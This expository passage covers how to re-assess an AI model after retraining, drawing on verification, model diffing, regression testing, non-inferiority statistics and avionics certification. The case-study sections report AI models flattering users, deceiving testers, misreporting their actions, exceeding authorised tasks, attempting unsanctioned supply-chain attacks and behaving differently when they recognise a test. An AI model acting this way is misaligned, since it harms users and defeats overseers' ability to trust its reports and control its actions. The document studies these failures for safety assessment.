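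Some of the newest research reuses verification work across different questions about the same network. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a method that carries over dead ends from one question to the next and runs up to 1.9 times faster. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that careless reuse of stored proofs can slow verification. Reuse across questions would help an assessor with many questions about one release more than an assessor comparing two.

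### The largest networks in 2026

Researchers in this field hold an annual competition in which each team's verifier attempts the same problems. The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. For its 18 problems, verifiers had to determine whether altering between one and all of an image's pixels could change the label. The inclusion of these problems doesn't mean that any verifier solved them.

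Alibaba's Qwen4-Max is about 17,000 times larger. Language models also use a design called the transformer, which is harder to verify than the simple layers above. The competition's benchmark for image transformers has two networks, with 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. Its designers used only two or three layers to make the problems manageable, and the networks label only about 60% of the test images correctly.

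Writing down the property is also much harder for a language model. In the aircraft example, the unsafe outputs are easy to define because there are only five possible pieces of advice. Nobody has a mathematical definition of every text that would help someone make a nerve agent. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that there are still no mathematical models of how a text's wording can vary while its meaning stays the same. The paper nevertheless predicts that verifying individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters, because the methods are scaling up. That may be right, but a proof of one narrow property would not cover most of what an approval has to establish.

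In the near term, a developer could verify the smaller networks around a language model. One of the competition's benchmarks uses tiny classifiers that sort users' messages, for example by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. A separate language model first turns each message into a list of 30 numbers, and the proof covers a box around the lists for known messages and their paraphrases. A developer that retrained such a classifier could reuse the old proof. The guarantee would be incomplete, because a new paraphrase might fall outside the box and the proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers.

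An assessor would have to trust the verifier too. The competition's organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one, and they include problems with known answers to expose faulty tools. Two researchers built the 2026 runner-up in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Computers round their arithmetic, so a property proved for exact numbers can narrowly fail when the network runs. In aviation, engineers who rely on a tool's output instead of doing their own checks may have to show that the tool is reliable, and a verifier would need the same treatment.

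### Comparing internal activity

Model diffing starts from a network's activations, the numbers its neurons produce while it processes a text. Unlike the parameters, activations differ for every text, so researchers give the old and new models the same text, record the activations at the same layer and subtract one set from the other. As with parameters, the subtraction makes sense only if the new model came from further training of the old one.

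The result is a list of thousands of numbers that nobody can interpret directly. Researchers can instead use this difference to steer the model, which exaggerates whatever the training changed, and then examine what the model writes.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder et al., 2025) compared models' activations before and after narrow fine-tuning. Some of the models had learned false facts, and others showed emergent misalignment. The researchers recorded the activation differences on the first few words of random text unrelated to the training. Steering the models with those differences made them produce text that resembled the fine-tuning data in format and subject. The researchers also built an AI agent to work out what each model had been trained on, and it did much better with access to the differences than agents that could only ask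 the model questions. The models came from three families and had between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters.

Comparing the activations of the old and new networks could help an assessor with a problem that impact analysis cannot solve. If wrong car-maintenance advice had slipped into the training data, for example, the comparison might give the developer a reason to test the new model on cars.

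The traces mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data. They suspect that the traces come from overfitting, where the model learns a small set of examples too closely. A commercial model's further training mixes many kinds of data, so a few thousand bad examples might leave no readable trace. Mixed data also hid misalignment from the standard tests, so it could make both methods fail at once. An assessor can therefore learn something from a strong trace, such as one of car maintenance, but very little from finding none.

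### Crosscoders and false discoveries

A single averaged difference blurs together everything that training changed. Anthropic researchers introduced a finer tool, the crosscoder, in 2024. It is a separate, smaller network that learns a dictionary of features, each of which ideally stands for one recognisable concept, from the activations of two models at once. For each word of text, it approximates the two models' activations like this:

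old activations ≈ f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + …

new activations ≈ f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + …

Here f₁ is how strongly the first feature is present at that word, a₁ is the pattern it makes in the old model, and b₁ is the pattern it makes in the new one. Both models share the same strengths, but each has its own patterns. If a feature's pattern shrinks to nothing in the old model but is large in the new one, training appears to have added that feature. A list of such features would be very useful to an assessor.

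But many of the "new" features on the early lists weren't new. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced the mistake to the way researchers had trained the crosscoders. To keep the dictionary simple, they penalised each feature in proportion to its strength and the size of its patterns. Suppose a feature's pattern has a true size of 1 in the new model and 0.3 in the old one, its strength is always 1, and the penalty is 0.6 times the size. For each model, the crosscoder picks the size d that minimises

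(true size − d)² + 0.6d

The minimum is 0.3 below the true size, so the crosscoder records 0.7 for the new model and 0 for the old one. A feature that both models share therefore appears to exist only in the new one. The same penalty could also make a crosscoder split one shared concept into two features, one for each model.

The researchers devised a test for these errors that measures how much of the old model's activity a supposedly new feature can account for. When they compared the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the standard crosscoder did badly. A crosscoder that keeps only the strongest features and has no penalty on size made far fewer of these errors. It also found features that seemed specific to the chat model, including one for false information and several for different reasons to refuse a request. Steering with the features changed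 the model's behaviour in the expected ways, which is better evidence than a plausible label.

Even a corrected crosscoder can miss a change. It has a limited number of features and reproduces the activations only approximately, so a change may lie in the part it fails to reproduce. The new model may also have the same features as the old one but use them differently. A developer can therefore use the list to choose extra tests, but a short list is no reason to run fewer tests.

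### Comparisons before a release

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025, describes one such comparison from a pre-release audit. Anthropic's researchers used a dictionary of features to compare versions of the model from earlier and later in post-training. They looked for features that had become more active on transcripts from tests of misbehaviour. Several of these seemed to represent fake or suspicious situations. When the researchers suppressed such features, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests.

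If a new model does better than the baseline on a safety test partly because it has learned to recognise tests, its score overstates the improvement, and an assessor who saw only the scores would not know. The researchers found this problem by comparing activations, then measured its effect by changing them.

Only someone with both sets of parameters can compare the networks directly. Customers who reach a model through the developer's service see only the text it produces, so an outside assessor needs special access or has to take the developer's word. The developer also has to keep the old checkpoint after retiring the model. A regulator that wanted this evidence would have to ask in advance for access and for the old checkpoint to be kept.

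### When the new model comes from a new pretraining run

Most of these methods rely on matching each part of the old network with the same part of the new one. After a new pretraining run, the parts no longer correspond. Suppose the old network has two hidden neurons, which compute 2x and 5x, and a new training run produces the same two in the opposite order. If the weights after them have also swapped places, the two networks compute the same function. But ReluDiff would compare 2x with 5x and find a large difference, and the ranges in the old proof would not fit the new neurons. IVAN also requires the two networks to have the same architecture, and a new generation of models often has a different one.

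Subtracting activations fails for the same reason. A crosscoder can still work, because it learns a separate set of patterns for each model and only the strengths of the patterns need to be shared. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) applies it to models with different architectures and divides the dictionary into features of the first model only, features of the second only and shared features. A feature reserved for one model cannot help to reproduce the other's activations, so training does not push it to become a shared one.

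In comparisons of open models, this method found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and one for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers had not set the crosscoder to look for either. An assessor comparing a new generation with the last would want to find differences like these.

However, the design brings back a version of the old difficulty. The researchers reserve part of the dictionary for each model, and the crosscoder will generally put features there even if the two models have nearly the same concepts. An assessor therefore can't treat a feature as new just because it appears in the reserved part, and has to check whether the other model responds to the same texts in some other way.

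Nobody can currently establish an upper limit on how much the behaviour of a model from a new pretraining run differs from its predecessor's. The developer can list suspected differences, but has to test the new model as thoroughly on subjects missing from the list as on those it includes.

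## Retesting after a change

A developer has to test a language model after further training, because neither a proof nor a comparison of the old and new networks can establish that the model is still safe. Rerunning only some of the tests it ran on the old model would take the least work, and for conventional software there is a proof of when this is enough.

### Which tests to rerun

In *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique* (1997), Rothermel and Harrold cite an estimate that regression testing can account for up to half the cost of maintaining a program. Engineers can rerun every test or select a subset. Selecting a subset saves money only if choosing the tests costs less than running the ones left out.

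Rothermel and Harrold's method starts with a map of each version of the program, with a box for every statement and arrows showing which statement can run next. An algorithm follows both maps together from the start until the statements differ, then selects every old test that reached that point. Their first example is a routine that averages the numbers in a file, with three tests: an empty file, a file containing −1 (which should produce an error) and a file containing 1, 2 and 3. A programmer adds one statement to the error handling and mistakenly deletes another from the part that adds up the numbers. The algorithm selects the second and third tests but not the first, which never reaches either change.

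They call a selection safe if it includes every existing test that could reveal a fault in the new version. They proved that theirs is safe if only the code differs between testing the old version and testing the new one. A test that runs only unchanged statements must then give the same result as before. If the engineers also replace the processor, the proof no longer applies. The proof also assumes that the old version passed all the tests, and that engineers have removed tests whose expected results are out of date, such as those in the flight computer example that required the altitude to freeze. It covers only existing tests, so the engineers may still have to write new ones.

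Aviation, nuclear and car standards all allow engineers to select which tests to repeat after a change. The FAA expects them to retest the software they changed and any software the change affects. Under the standard the NRC endorses, engineers repeat the earlier checks that the change undermined, and European nuclear regulators apply this to every change to a safety system, however minor. Under ISO 26262, the carmaker uses an impact analysis to decide what to retest. Newer guidance for aircraft and cars treats a retrained neural network as changed and calls for engineers to verify it again.

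The proof leads to the same conclusion. Nearly every parameter takes part in every answer, so after fine-tuning every test uses parameters that have changed, and the only safe selection is the whole set of tests. A developer that changes only a tool, such as web search, could skip the tests in which the model never uses it, provided that the instructions describing the tool stay the same. Even then, the skipped tests may give slightly different results if rerun, because language models usually choose their words partly at random.

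After a model is changed, it is practical to rerun all the automated tests, but much less practical to rerun tests that need outside specialists and take weeks. Developers therefore rerun only some tests, usually leaving out the expensive ones, without proof that those would have given the same results as before the change.

### Equal scores and different failures

After rerunning the tests, the obvious next step is to compare the two scores. However, two models can have nearly the same score and fail on different cases. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, trained the same design of image classifier twice on the same data. The first network mislabelled 30.24% of the test images and the second 30.29%. For every 10,000 images, the results work out like this:

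| | Second network right | Second network wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network right | 6,332 | 644 | 6,976 |
| First network wrong | 639 | 2,385 | 3,024 |
| Total | 6,971 | 3,029 | 10,000 |

The 644 images that only the first network labelled correctly are negative flips. The totals differ by five images, but a customer who switched from the first network to the second would meet 644 new mistakes. Any of these could cause trouble if the customer had built other software around the first network's behaviour. Yan and colleagues divide the negative flips by all the test images, which gives 6.4%. Other researchers divide them by the images that the old network got right, which gives 9.2% here, so it helps to check which figure a paper reports.

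A developer can reduce negative flips during training. Yan and colleagues trained the second network to stay close to the first, with extra weight on the images the first had labelled correctly. Negative flips fell from 6.44% to 2.35%, and the error rate rose slightly, to 30.47%.

Language models also have negative flips, even when the new version is clearly better on average. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates to small open models, each of which raised average accuracy by between 4 and 20 percentage points. On a set of short programming tasks, the old models solved between 43 and 125, and each successor failed 10 to 17 of the tasks its predecessor had solved. In one of these, *n* cars drive in each direction and the program must count the collisions. The old model correctly answered *n* × *n*, but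 the new model answered *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

If flips occurred mainly where the old model had been unsure, the developer could concentrate on those cases. Sheng and Lu found this pattern in multiple-choice questions, but it was weaker in mathematics and mostly close to chance in programming. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This repaired some flips but lost some of the new model's correct answers. Of three cases they describe, only one showed a clear net gain. The method also requires the developer to keep the old model running.

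Some apparent flips are due to chance. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked each model 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each and counted a change only if it was larger than the model's normal variation. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. The new version did reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%, and it got worse in physics and better in law, economics and psychology. A comparison based on one answer per question missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it found were not reliable. For Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, chance alone could have produced as many deteriorations as Cacioli observed. All four models were small by current standards, so the rates may not apply to larger ones.

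The same kind of comparison works for safety. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 on 719 combinations of a coding task and the software that runs the model. Opus 4.6 did harm in at least one of four runs on 403 combinations, and Opus 4.8 on 183. Both did harm on 176, so the update removed 227 failures and introduced seven. If two versions are equally safe, new failures should be about as common as removed ones, as they were for the image classifiers. McNemar's test, which *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses to compare methods on the same items, measures how far the two counts are from an even split. A split of 227 to seven is very strong evidence that the newer model is safer on average. A careful assessor would still examine the seven new failures, though some may be due to chance because each model had only four runs per combination.

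Other successors have become less safe. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares successive models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. Misbehaviour became less common in five families and more common in four, although only the increases in GPT and Grok were larger than sampling noise. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tests three 2025 versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro for willingness to argue for harmful positions and reports large differences between them. The May version attempted this very often on extreme topics, against Google's own policy, and the June version did so much less often.

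### How many tests a no-worse claim needs

If the old and new models each fail three of 300 test requests, an ordinary significance test would find no difference between them. But with so few tests, the new model's true failure rate could easily be twice the old one's. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns that a non-significant difference can occur either because the two systems are equal or because the test is too small.

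Medical researchers have the same problem when they want to show that a shorter or cheaper treatment is nearly as good as the usual one. They use a non-inferiority test. To apply one to a language model, the developer first sets a margin, ε, which is the largest rise in the failure rate that it would accept. The test starts from the assumption that the new model's failure rate is higher by at least ε, and the model passes only if the results are strong enough to reject that assumption.

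If *f*ₒ and *f*ₙ are the measured failure rates of the old and new models, and each model gets *n* trials, the new model passes if

(*f*ₙ − *f*ₒ) + 1.645 × √[*f*ₙ(1 − *f*ₙ)/*n* + *f*ₒ(1 − *f*ₒ)/*n*] < ε

The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary from one set of trials to another. With the factor of 1.645, a model that is really worse by ε has at most a 5% chance of passing.

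Suppose the old model fails 49 of 4,900 requests (1%), the new one fails 54 (1.1%), and the margin is 0.5 percentage points. The measured difference is 0.10 points and the standard error is 0.21, so the upper bound on the difference (the measured difference plus 1.645 standard errors) is about 0.44. This is below the margin, so the new model passes, although it did slightly worse. With 60 failures the bound would be 0.57, and the new model would not pass. In the test with 300 requests and three failures each, the bound is 1.34, so the identical scores are not enough to show that the new model is within the margin.

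The developer should also choose *n* so that a model as good as the old one will probably pass. For an 80% chance, the formula is

*n* ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*)/ε²

where *p* is the failure rate of both models. The number of trials rises quickly as failures become rarer. In each row below, the margin is half the old failure rate.

| Old model's failure rate | Largest acceptable rise | Trials per model |
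|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 points | about 4,900 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 points | about 49,400 |
| 0.01% | 0.005 points | about 495,000 |

A developer can run half a million short automated tests, but not half a million sessions with a chemical weapons expert or half a million programming tasks that each take hours. These slower tests cover the gravest risks, for which a failure rate of 0.01% may be too high.

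Giving both models the same requests makes a smaller test possible if they tend to fail on the same ones, because the shared failures cancel out. If the models in the first row shared half of their failures, about 2,500 requests would be enough. Some statisticians would also count the old system's record as evidence about the new one, which could reduce the number further.

The calculation is simpler if the new model passes every test. A model with failure rate *p* passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* tests without a failure the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*. At that confidence level, showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 tests without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000. A model that passed all 40 scenarios of the benchmark for nine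 product families might still fail about 7% of the time on similar scenarios.

All these figures assume that the tests are independent and resemble what the model will meet in use. Asking 49 questions 100 times each doesn't give 4,900 independent trials, since the model may get the same few questions wrong every time. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes a version of the non-inferiority test for clustered results like these. Safety testers also write requests to provoke bad behaviour, so the failure rate on their tests isn't the rate that ordinary users will see. It can still be used to compare two models if the requests are about equally provoking to both.

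### Choosing the margin

The result of a non-inferiority test depends heavily on the margin. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) cites a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of amoxicillin for children with pneumonia, where researchers accepted a margin of 8 percentage points. If the old model fails 1% of the time, a successor could fail almost nine times as often and still be within that margin. The margin for a rare and serious failure therefore has to be small compared with the old failure rate, and a smaller margin requires more trials.

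Developers will be tempted to set the margin by what their test can detect. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* uses 2 points for accuracy, which is about the smallest difference that its paired comparison could detect, and recommends a smaller margin where mistakes are more serious. That is reasonable for a research paper, but in a safety decision the developer should base the margin on the harm that the extra failures would do, and fix it before seeing the results. The EU's Code of Practice allows only a "negligible" margin but gives no number.

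The developer normally has several risks to test. If a new model is exactly as safe as the old one and has an 80% chance of passing each test, it will pass ten independent tests only about 11% of the time. The developer may be inclined to rerun the tests that went badly, but reruns also make a less safe model more likely to pass. A model that is worse by the full margin has a 5% chance of passing on a single attempt, and a 14% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. Larger tests make good models less likely to fail by chance. Developers could also agree in advance how many attempts they will count.

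### GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users passed OpenAI's tests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of users' feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they may have pushed the model towards flattery. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, which weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check.

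OpenAI's tests of the combined model included an A/B test, which gives the old version to some users and the new one to others. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up ratings, which it had just trained the model to increase, so a flattering model would probably do well. Some expert testers had doubts about the model but did not specifically report flattery, and the company decided to release the update.

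The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was flattering users and encouraging their anger, doubts and impulsive decisions. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the problem, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

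Repeating the tests would have made the scores more precise but would not have caught this, because none of the tests measured flattery. Before release, OpenAI's only evidence of the problem was the testers' impressions. It has since said that such impressions can block a launch even when the measurements look good, and it planned to let volunteers try some updates before release.

OpenAI's tests did stop a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company had prepared for release in October 2026 as the successor to GPT-6 Astra. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, people expected a major improvement, especially on tasks that the model handles without human help. On 28 September the company said it had shelved the release. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that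 the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not always disclose accurately what it had done and, without asking, went beyond the tasks that testers had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

The model had improved in other ways, and was less likely to stop before finishing a task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. A test score that combined capability with safety could therefore have gone up while the model became more dangerous. Jain said it was hard to make an agent that pushes through obstacles but stays within its permitted scope. OpenAI planned to investigate what had caused the deterioration.

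Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but doesn't name them. Without the names or the scores, outsiders can't tell how large the drop was, or whether OpenAI required the new model to score within a margin of the old one or to meet a fixed standard. The next Astra model OpenAI released was GPT-6.2.

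GPT-6 Astra might have failed a no-worse test. AISI gave it simulated cybersecurity tasks before its release. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, it completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, an attempt to slip malicious code into software that others rely on, in 29.2% of attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none of a smaller set. AISI ran the tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, so the results compare only the networks. GPT-6 Astra is much worse than its predecessors on this test, but the complete products might compare differently. A no-worse claim should therefore specify whether it covers the network or the complete product.

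### When old and new scores are not comparable

Even a large test with a sensible margin can mislead if the two scores don't measure the same thing. The simplest cause is a saturated test, where the old model already scores so high that the new one has almost no room to score higher. Questions that are too hard cause a similar problem. In Cacioli's comparison of Llama 3 and 3.1, both models got the same result in all ten attempts on 52% of the questions, always right or always wrong, so these questions gave no information about the difference between the models.

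A weak model can also look safe because it can't finish a harmful task. *V³AST-Bench* therefore compares two models only on tasks where both meet a minimum standard of capability. This makes the comparison fairer but discards the tasks that only the newer model can do, which an assessor would most want to examine.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, is a harder problem because it can change from version to version. Suppose both the old and new versions do something harmful in 1% of cases when they recognise a test and in 10% when they don't. If the old version recognises 20% of the tests, its measured failure rate is 8.2% (0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10%). If the new version recognises 80%, its measured rate is 2.8%. The new version appears about three times as safe, but the two would behave identically in real use, where neither sees signs of a test.

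Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that believes nothing is real may attack more freely. AISI noted that GPT-6 Astra's awareness of the simulation could have affected some of its behaviour, and the model sometimes justified going out of scope by reasoning that the action was harmless. AISI still counted the attacks as failures to follow instructions, which seems right, but nobody can say how much of the rise from 6.3% to 29.2% is due to awareness. Developers can try to measure the effect by making tests more realistic or by suppressing the internal features associated with suspicion, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

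Testers also get better every year at elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do through better prompts, tools and further training. If they tested the old model with last year's methods and the new one with this year's, some of the difference in scores comes from the methods. Using the same prompt for both doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either, because which model scores higher can depend on the prompt. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had language models judge how relevant a passage was to a search query. Agreement with human judges fell from 55.8% for GPT-4o Mini to 35.6% for GPT-5 Mini with one set of instructions, but rose from 39.0% to 45.1% with another.

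Their results also matter for scoring tests, because developers often use one language model to grade another's answers. If they replace the grader with its successor, the scores can change even if the tested model hasn't. This can happen even when the new grader is better on average. Yu and colleagues found that Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with human judges more often than version 3.1 did, but misjudged 5.7% of the cases that 3.1 had judged correctly. To meet Rothermel and Harrold's requirement that nothing changes except the program, developers therefore have to keep the grader, the prompts and the tools the same.

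The best remedy is to run the old and new models side by side with the latest methods and the same grader, but the old model may no longer be available. While researchers were designing the test for *It's the Thought that Counts*, Google twice changed the versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro available to them and began withdrawing the earlier ones. They had saved their results from the earlier versions, so they tested the June version on a slightly older set of topics to match those results. This worked because the topics had barely changed. If they had found a much better way to provoke the behaviour, they could not have tried it on the withdrawn versions.

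## Reusing approval for the parts that did not change

Rerunning every test after every change is expensive, so makers of aircraft electronics try to avoid it. They design a computer so that its parts can't interfere with one another, assemble the evidence for each part separately, and reuse that evidence for the parts they don't change. An AI developer could also save a lot of work this way if it could find parts of its system that stay the same.

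### Shared computers in aircraft

Older airliners have a separate box for almost every electronic function. In integrated modular avionics (IMA), several functions share one computer, which saves weight and wiring. Engineers call the shared hardware and its operating system the platform, and they call the programs that run on it hosted applications. Different companies often supply the platform and the applications.

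When aircraft functions share a computer, they can fail in new ways. EASA's *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* (2018) warns that one fault in the platform can disable several functions at once, and that applications that worked separately may compete for the same resources. EASA therefore wants evidence that the functions are as well isolated as they would be on separate computers.

Most of this isolation comes from partitioning. EASA calls partitioning robust if it holds in all circumstances, including hardware failures, design errors and abnormal behaviour. A typical operating system for this purpose gives each application its own area of memory and a fixed slot in a repeating time frame. If the weather display gets stuck in a loop, it uses up only its own slot, and the autopilot still runs on time. If the display tries to write to the autopilot's memory, the hardware blocks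 it.

Some connections between applications are deliberate, such as the altitude reading that the autopilot needs. Krodel and Romanski (2008), in *Handbook for Real-Time Operating Systems Integration and Component Integration Considerations*, call these intended coupling. Engineers design and test these connections, and rely on partitioning to prevent unintended ones. Small effects can still pass between partitions. Applications that take turns on a processor share its cache, a small and fast memory, so one application can change how quickly the next one runs without touching its data.

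The platform's supplier must also define its usage domain, the complete list of conditions users must meet for its guarantees to hold. These include the permitted settings, the rules for using the platform, and the temperatures and vibration it can withstand. If an aircraft maker fails to meet any of these conditions, the guarantees lapse, even though the platform has not changed.

If the partitions are robust and every application stays within the usage domain, a company can add an application without invalidating what it has already verified about the others. EASA's name for this property is composability. The industry standard for IMA, DO-297 in the US and ED-124 in Europe, divides the work into six tasks:

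1. accepting a module or platform;
2. accepting an application;
3. accepting the complete IMA system, with all its applications;
4. integrating the system into the aircraft;
5. changing an accepted module or application;
6. reusing one in another project.

Suppose a company adds a weather display to a computer that already runs the autopilot and the radio tuning. The evidence from task 1 remains valid. The company does task 2 for the weather display, then returns to task 3 to check that the three applications together stay within the platform's limits on time and memory. The company doesn't have to verify the autopilot again from the beginning. EASA calls this incremental certification, in which it agrees to give credit for modules or applications considered independently, based on work done at intermediate steps.

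The FAA's *Integrated Modular Avionics Development, Verification, Integration, and Approval Using RTCA/DO-297* (2013) allows a company to reuse only the evidence from tasks 1 and 2. The company can't transfer the acceptance of a complete IMA system, or of its installation, to another aircraft.

### Credit for a software component

The US has a more detailed scheme for software on its own, such as an operating system or a library of mathematical routines. Before 2004 the FAA had no standard way for one company to reuse evidence that another had produced. The supplier had to submit everything again for each project or trace it back to the old approval. Under the FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004), the supplier claims full, partial or no credit for each objective of DO-178B, the edition of the airborne software standard then in force. The supplier must also state its assumptions and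 the work left for the integrator, the company that puts the component into a larger system.

A supplier's claims for an operating system might look like this.

| Objective | Credit | Assumption | Work left for the integrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source code follows the coding standards | Full | The source code is the same | None, once it has confirmed the assumption |
| The compiled program meets its requirements | Partial | The compiler and its settings are the same | Rerun the supplied tests on the new processor |
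| All the software fits the available time and memory | None | | Measure it in the finished system |

If the integrator doesn't meet an assumption, it gets no credit for the related objective. Once the FAA has certified the first product that contains the component, it writes the supplier an acceptance letter. Later integrators can then use the component without further FAA review of its data if it is unchanged, they stay within the limits in the letter, and the new use raises no safety concerns. They must also investigate any problems the component has had in service.

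The assumptions can be easy to miss. Aviation Today describes a graphics library that draws the horizon on a pilot's display, written for aircraft that never bank more than 90 degrees. The code could work correctly for years and then draw the wrong thing in an aircraft that rolls further. The supplier would have to declare the limit before anyone could safely reuse the library. Krodel and Romanski describe a similar problem with unused functions. If earlier aircraft never used an operating system's file storage, there may be no evidence to support using it in the next one.

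The letter stops applying when anyone changes the component. The company then has to do an impact analysis and have the component accepted again as part of a new project. Under the FAA's IMA guidance, software also loses its credit if the hardware or operational use changes, and a processor from the same family doesn't automatically count as the same hardware. The FAA can also cancel a letter for an IMA component that contributes to an accident or turns out to have been built from incorrect requirements.

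The savings depend on how often companies reuse a component. An operating system's core may have 100,000 to 200,000 lines, and a software executive told Aviation Today that one person can check about 20 lines a day, so a full review would take one person 5,000 to 10,000 working days. But preparing the evidence for reuse takes work too. BAE Systems considered reuse for a helicopter's flight controls and found that it would cost more than the traditional approach, although one of its directors said he would see the benefit with four or five similar applications. A language model would easily exceed that number, since thousands of products may use the same one.

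EASA does not accept these letters. It approves aircraft types, changes to them, and equipment that meets a published standard. Only the equipment approval, called an ETSO authorisation, gives formal credit that a company can use in another aircraft. Companies can still submit old evidence, but they have to show that it suits the new project. The European rule makes some companies repeat work, but it also prevents a letter from being mistaken for an approval of uses that nobody examined. That mistake would be a serious risk with an AI model that people can use for almost anything.

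### Old software in a new aircraft

Companies also reuse software that nobody designed for reuse. Under AC 20-115D, the FAA expects them to look at its history first, including safety problems in service, mandatory corrections and unresolved faults. They must then check that its development met a standard high enough for its new use. If both checks are satisfactory and the software needs no modification, the original approval can stand.

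DO-178C also calls for an assessment when software moves to a different aircraft, processor or compiler, even if the software is identical. It lets a company use service history to make up for some missing development evidence if the company can show that the software stayed under version control, that users reported problems reliably and that the earlier operating conditions were similar to the new ones. The conditions must be similar because years of good service provide little evidence of how the software will behave in conditions it has not encountered.

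### Ariane 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 40 seconds into its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the official inquiry report, traced the accident to software that had worked on Ariane 4. The software ran in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and motion. According to Furniss, a journalist at Flight International, the system had flown on 57 successful Ariane 4 launches.

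One function in this software aligned the measuring equipment before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that controllers could restart a countdown quickly after a late hold. Ariane 5 didn't need this, according to the board's findings in Linköping University's *Tema TTIT62*, but the engineers left the function running.

The function calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity about five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value exceeded the limit, the conversion failed and the unit shut down. The backup unit, running the same software, had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles so far that the rocket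 turned sharply and broke up.

The programmers had protected some conversions against this error but not this one, partly to limit the load on the processor. They had reason to think the value would stay small, and on Ariane 4 it did. But their reasoning was hard to find in the documentation, and the specification for Ariane 5's unit did not include the new rocket's trajectory. In EASA's terms for avionics, Ariane 5 was outside the software's usage domain, and nobody had written down the limit where Ariane 5's engineers would check it.

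Simulating the new flight with the real equipment would probably have revealed the fault. According to ESA's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report* (1996), the simulations left out the alignment function and the tests weren't representative enough. Rerunning Ariane 4's tests would not have helped, because the software would have passed them again.

People still disagree about whether to call this a software failure. An analysis published by the University of Bielefeld argues that the single root cause was a fault in the engineering of the whole system. That seems fair, since the software did what its designers intended and the mistake was putting it in a different rocket. The first item in ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* is to turn off the alignment function after lift-off, along with any other software the flight doesn't need.

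### Finding the unchanged parts of an AI system

After ordinary fine-tuning, nearly every parameter in a network may be slightly different. But a developer can keep the original parameters fixed and train a small addition called an adapter. In the most common design, a layer that used to turn its input x into Wx now produces

Wx + BAx

where W holds the original weights, and B and A are two much smaller tables of new ones. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With 16 columns in B and 16 rows in A, the adapter adds 131,072, or 0.8% as many.

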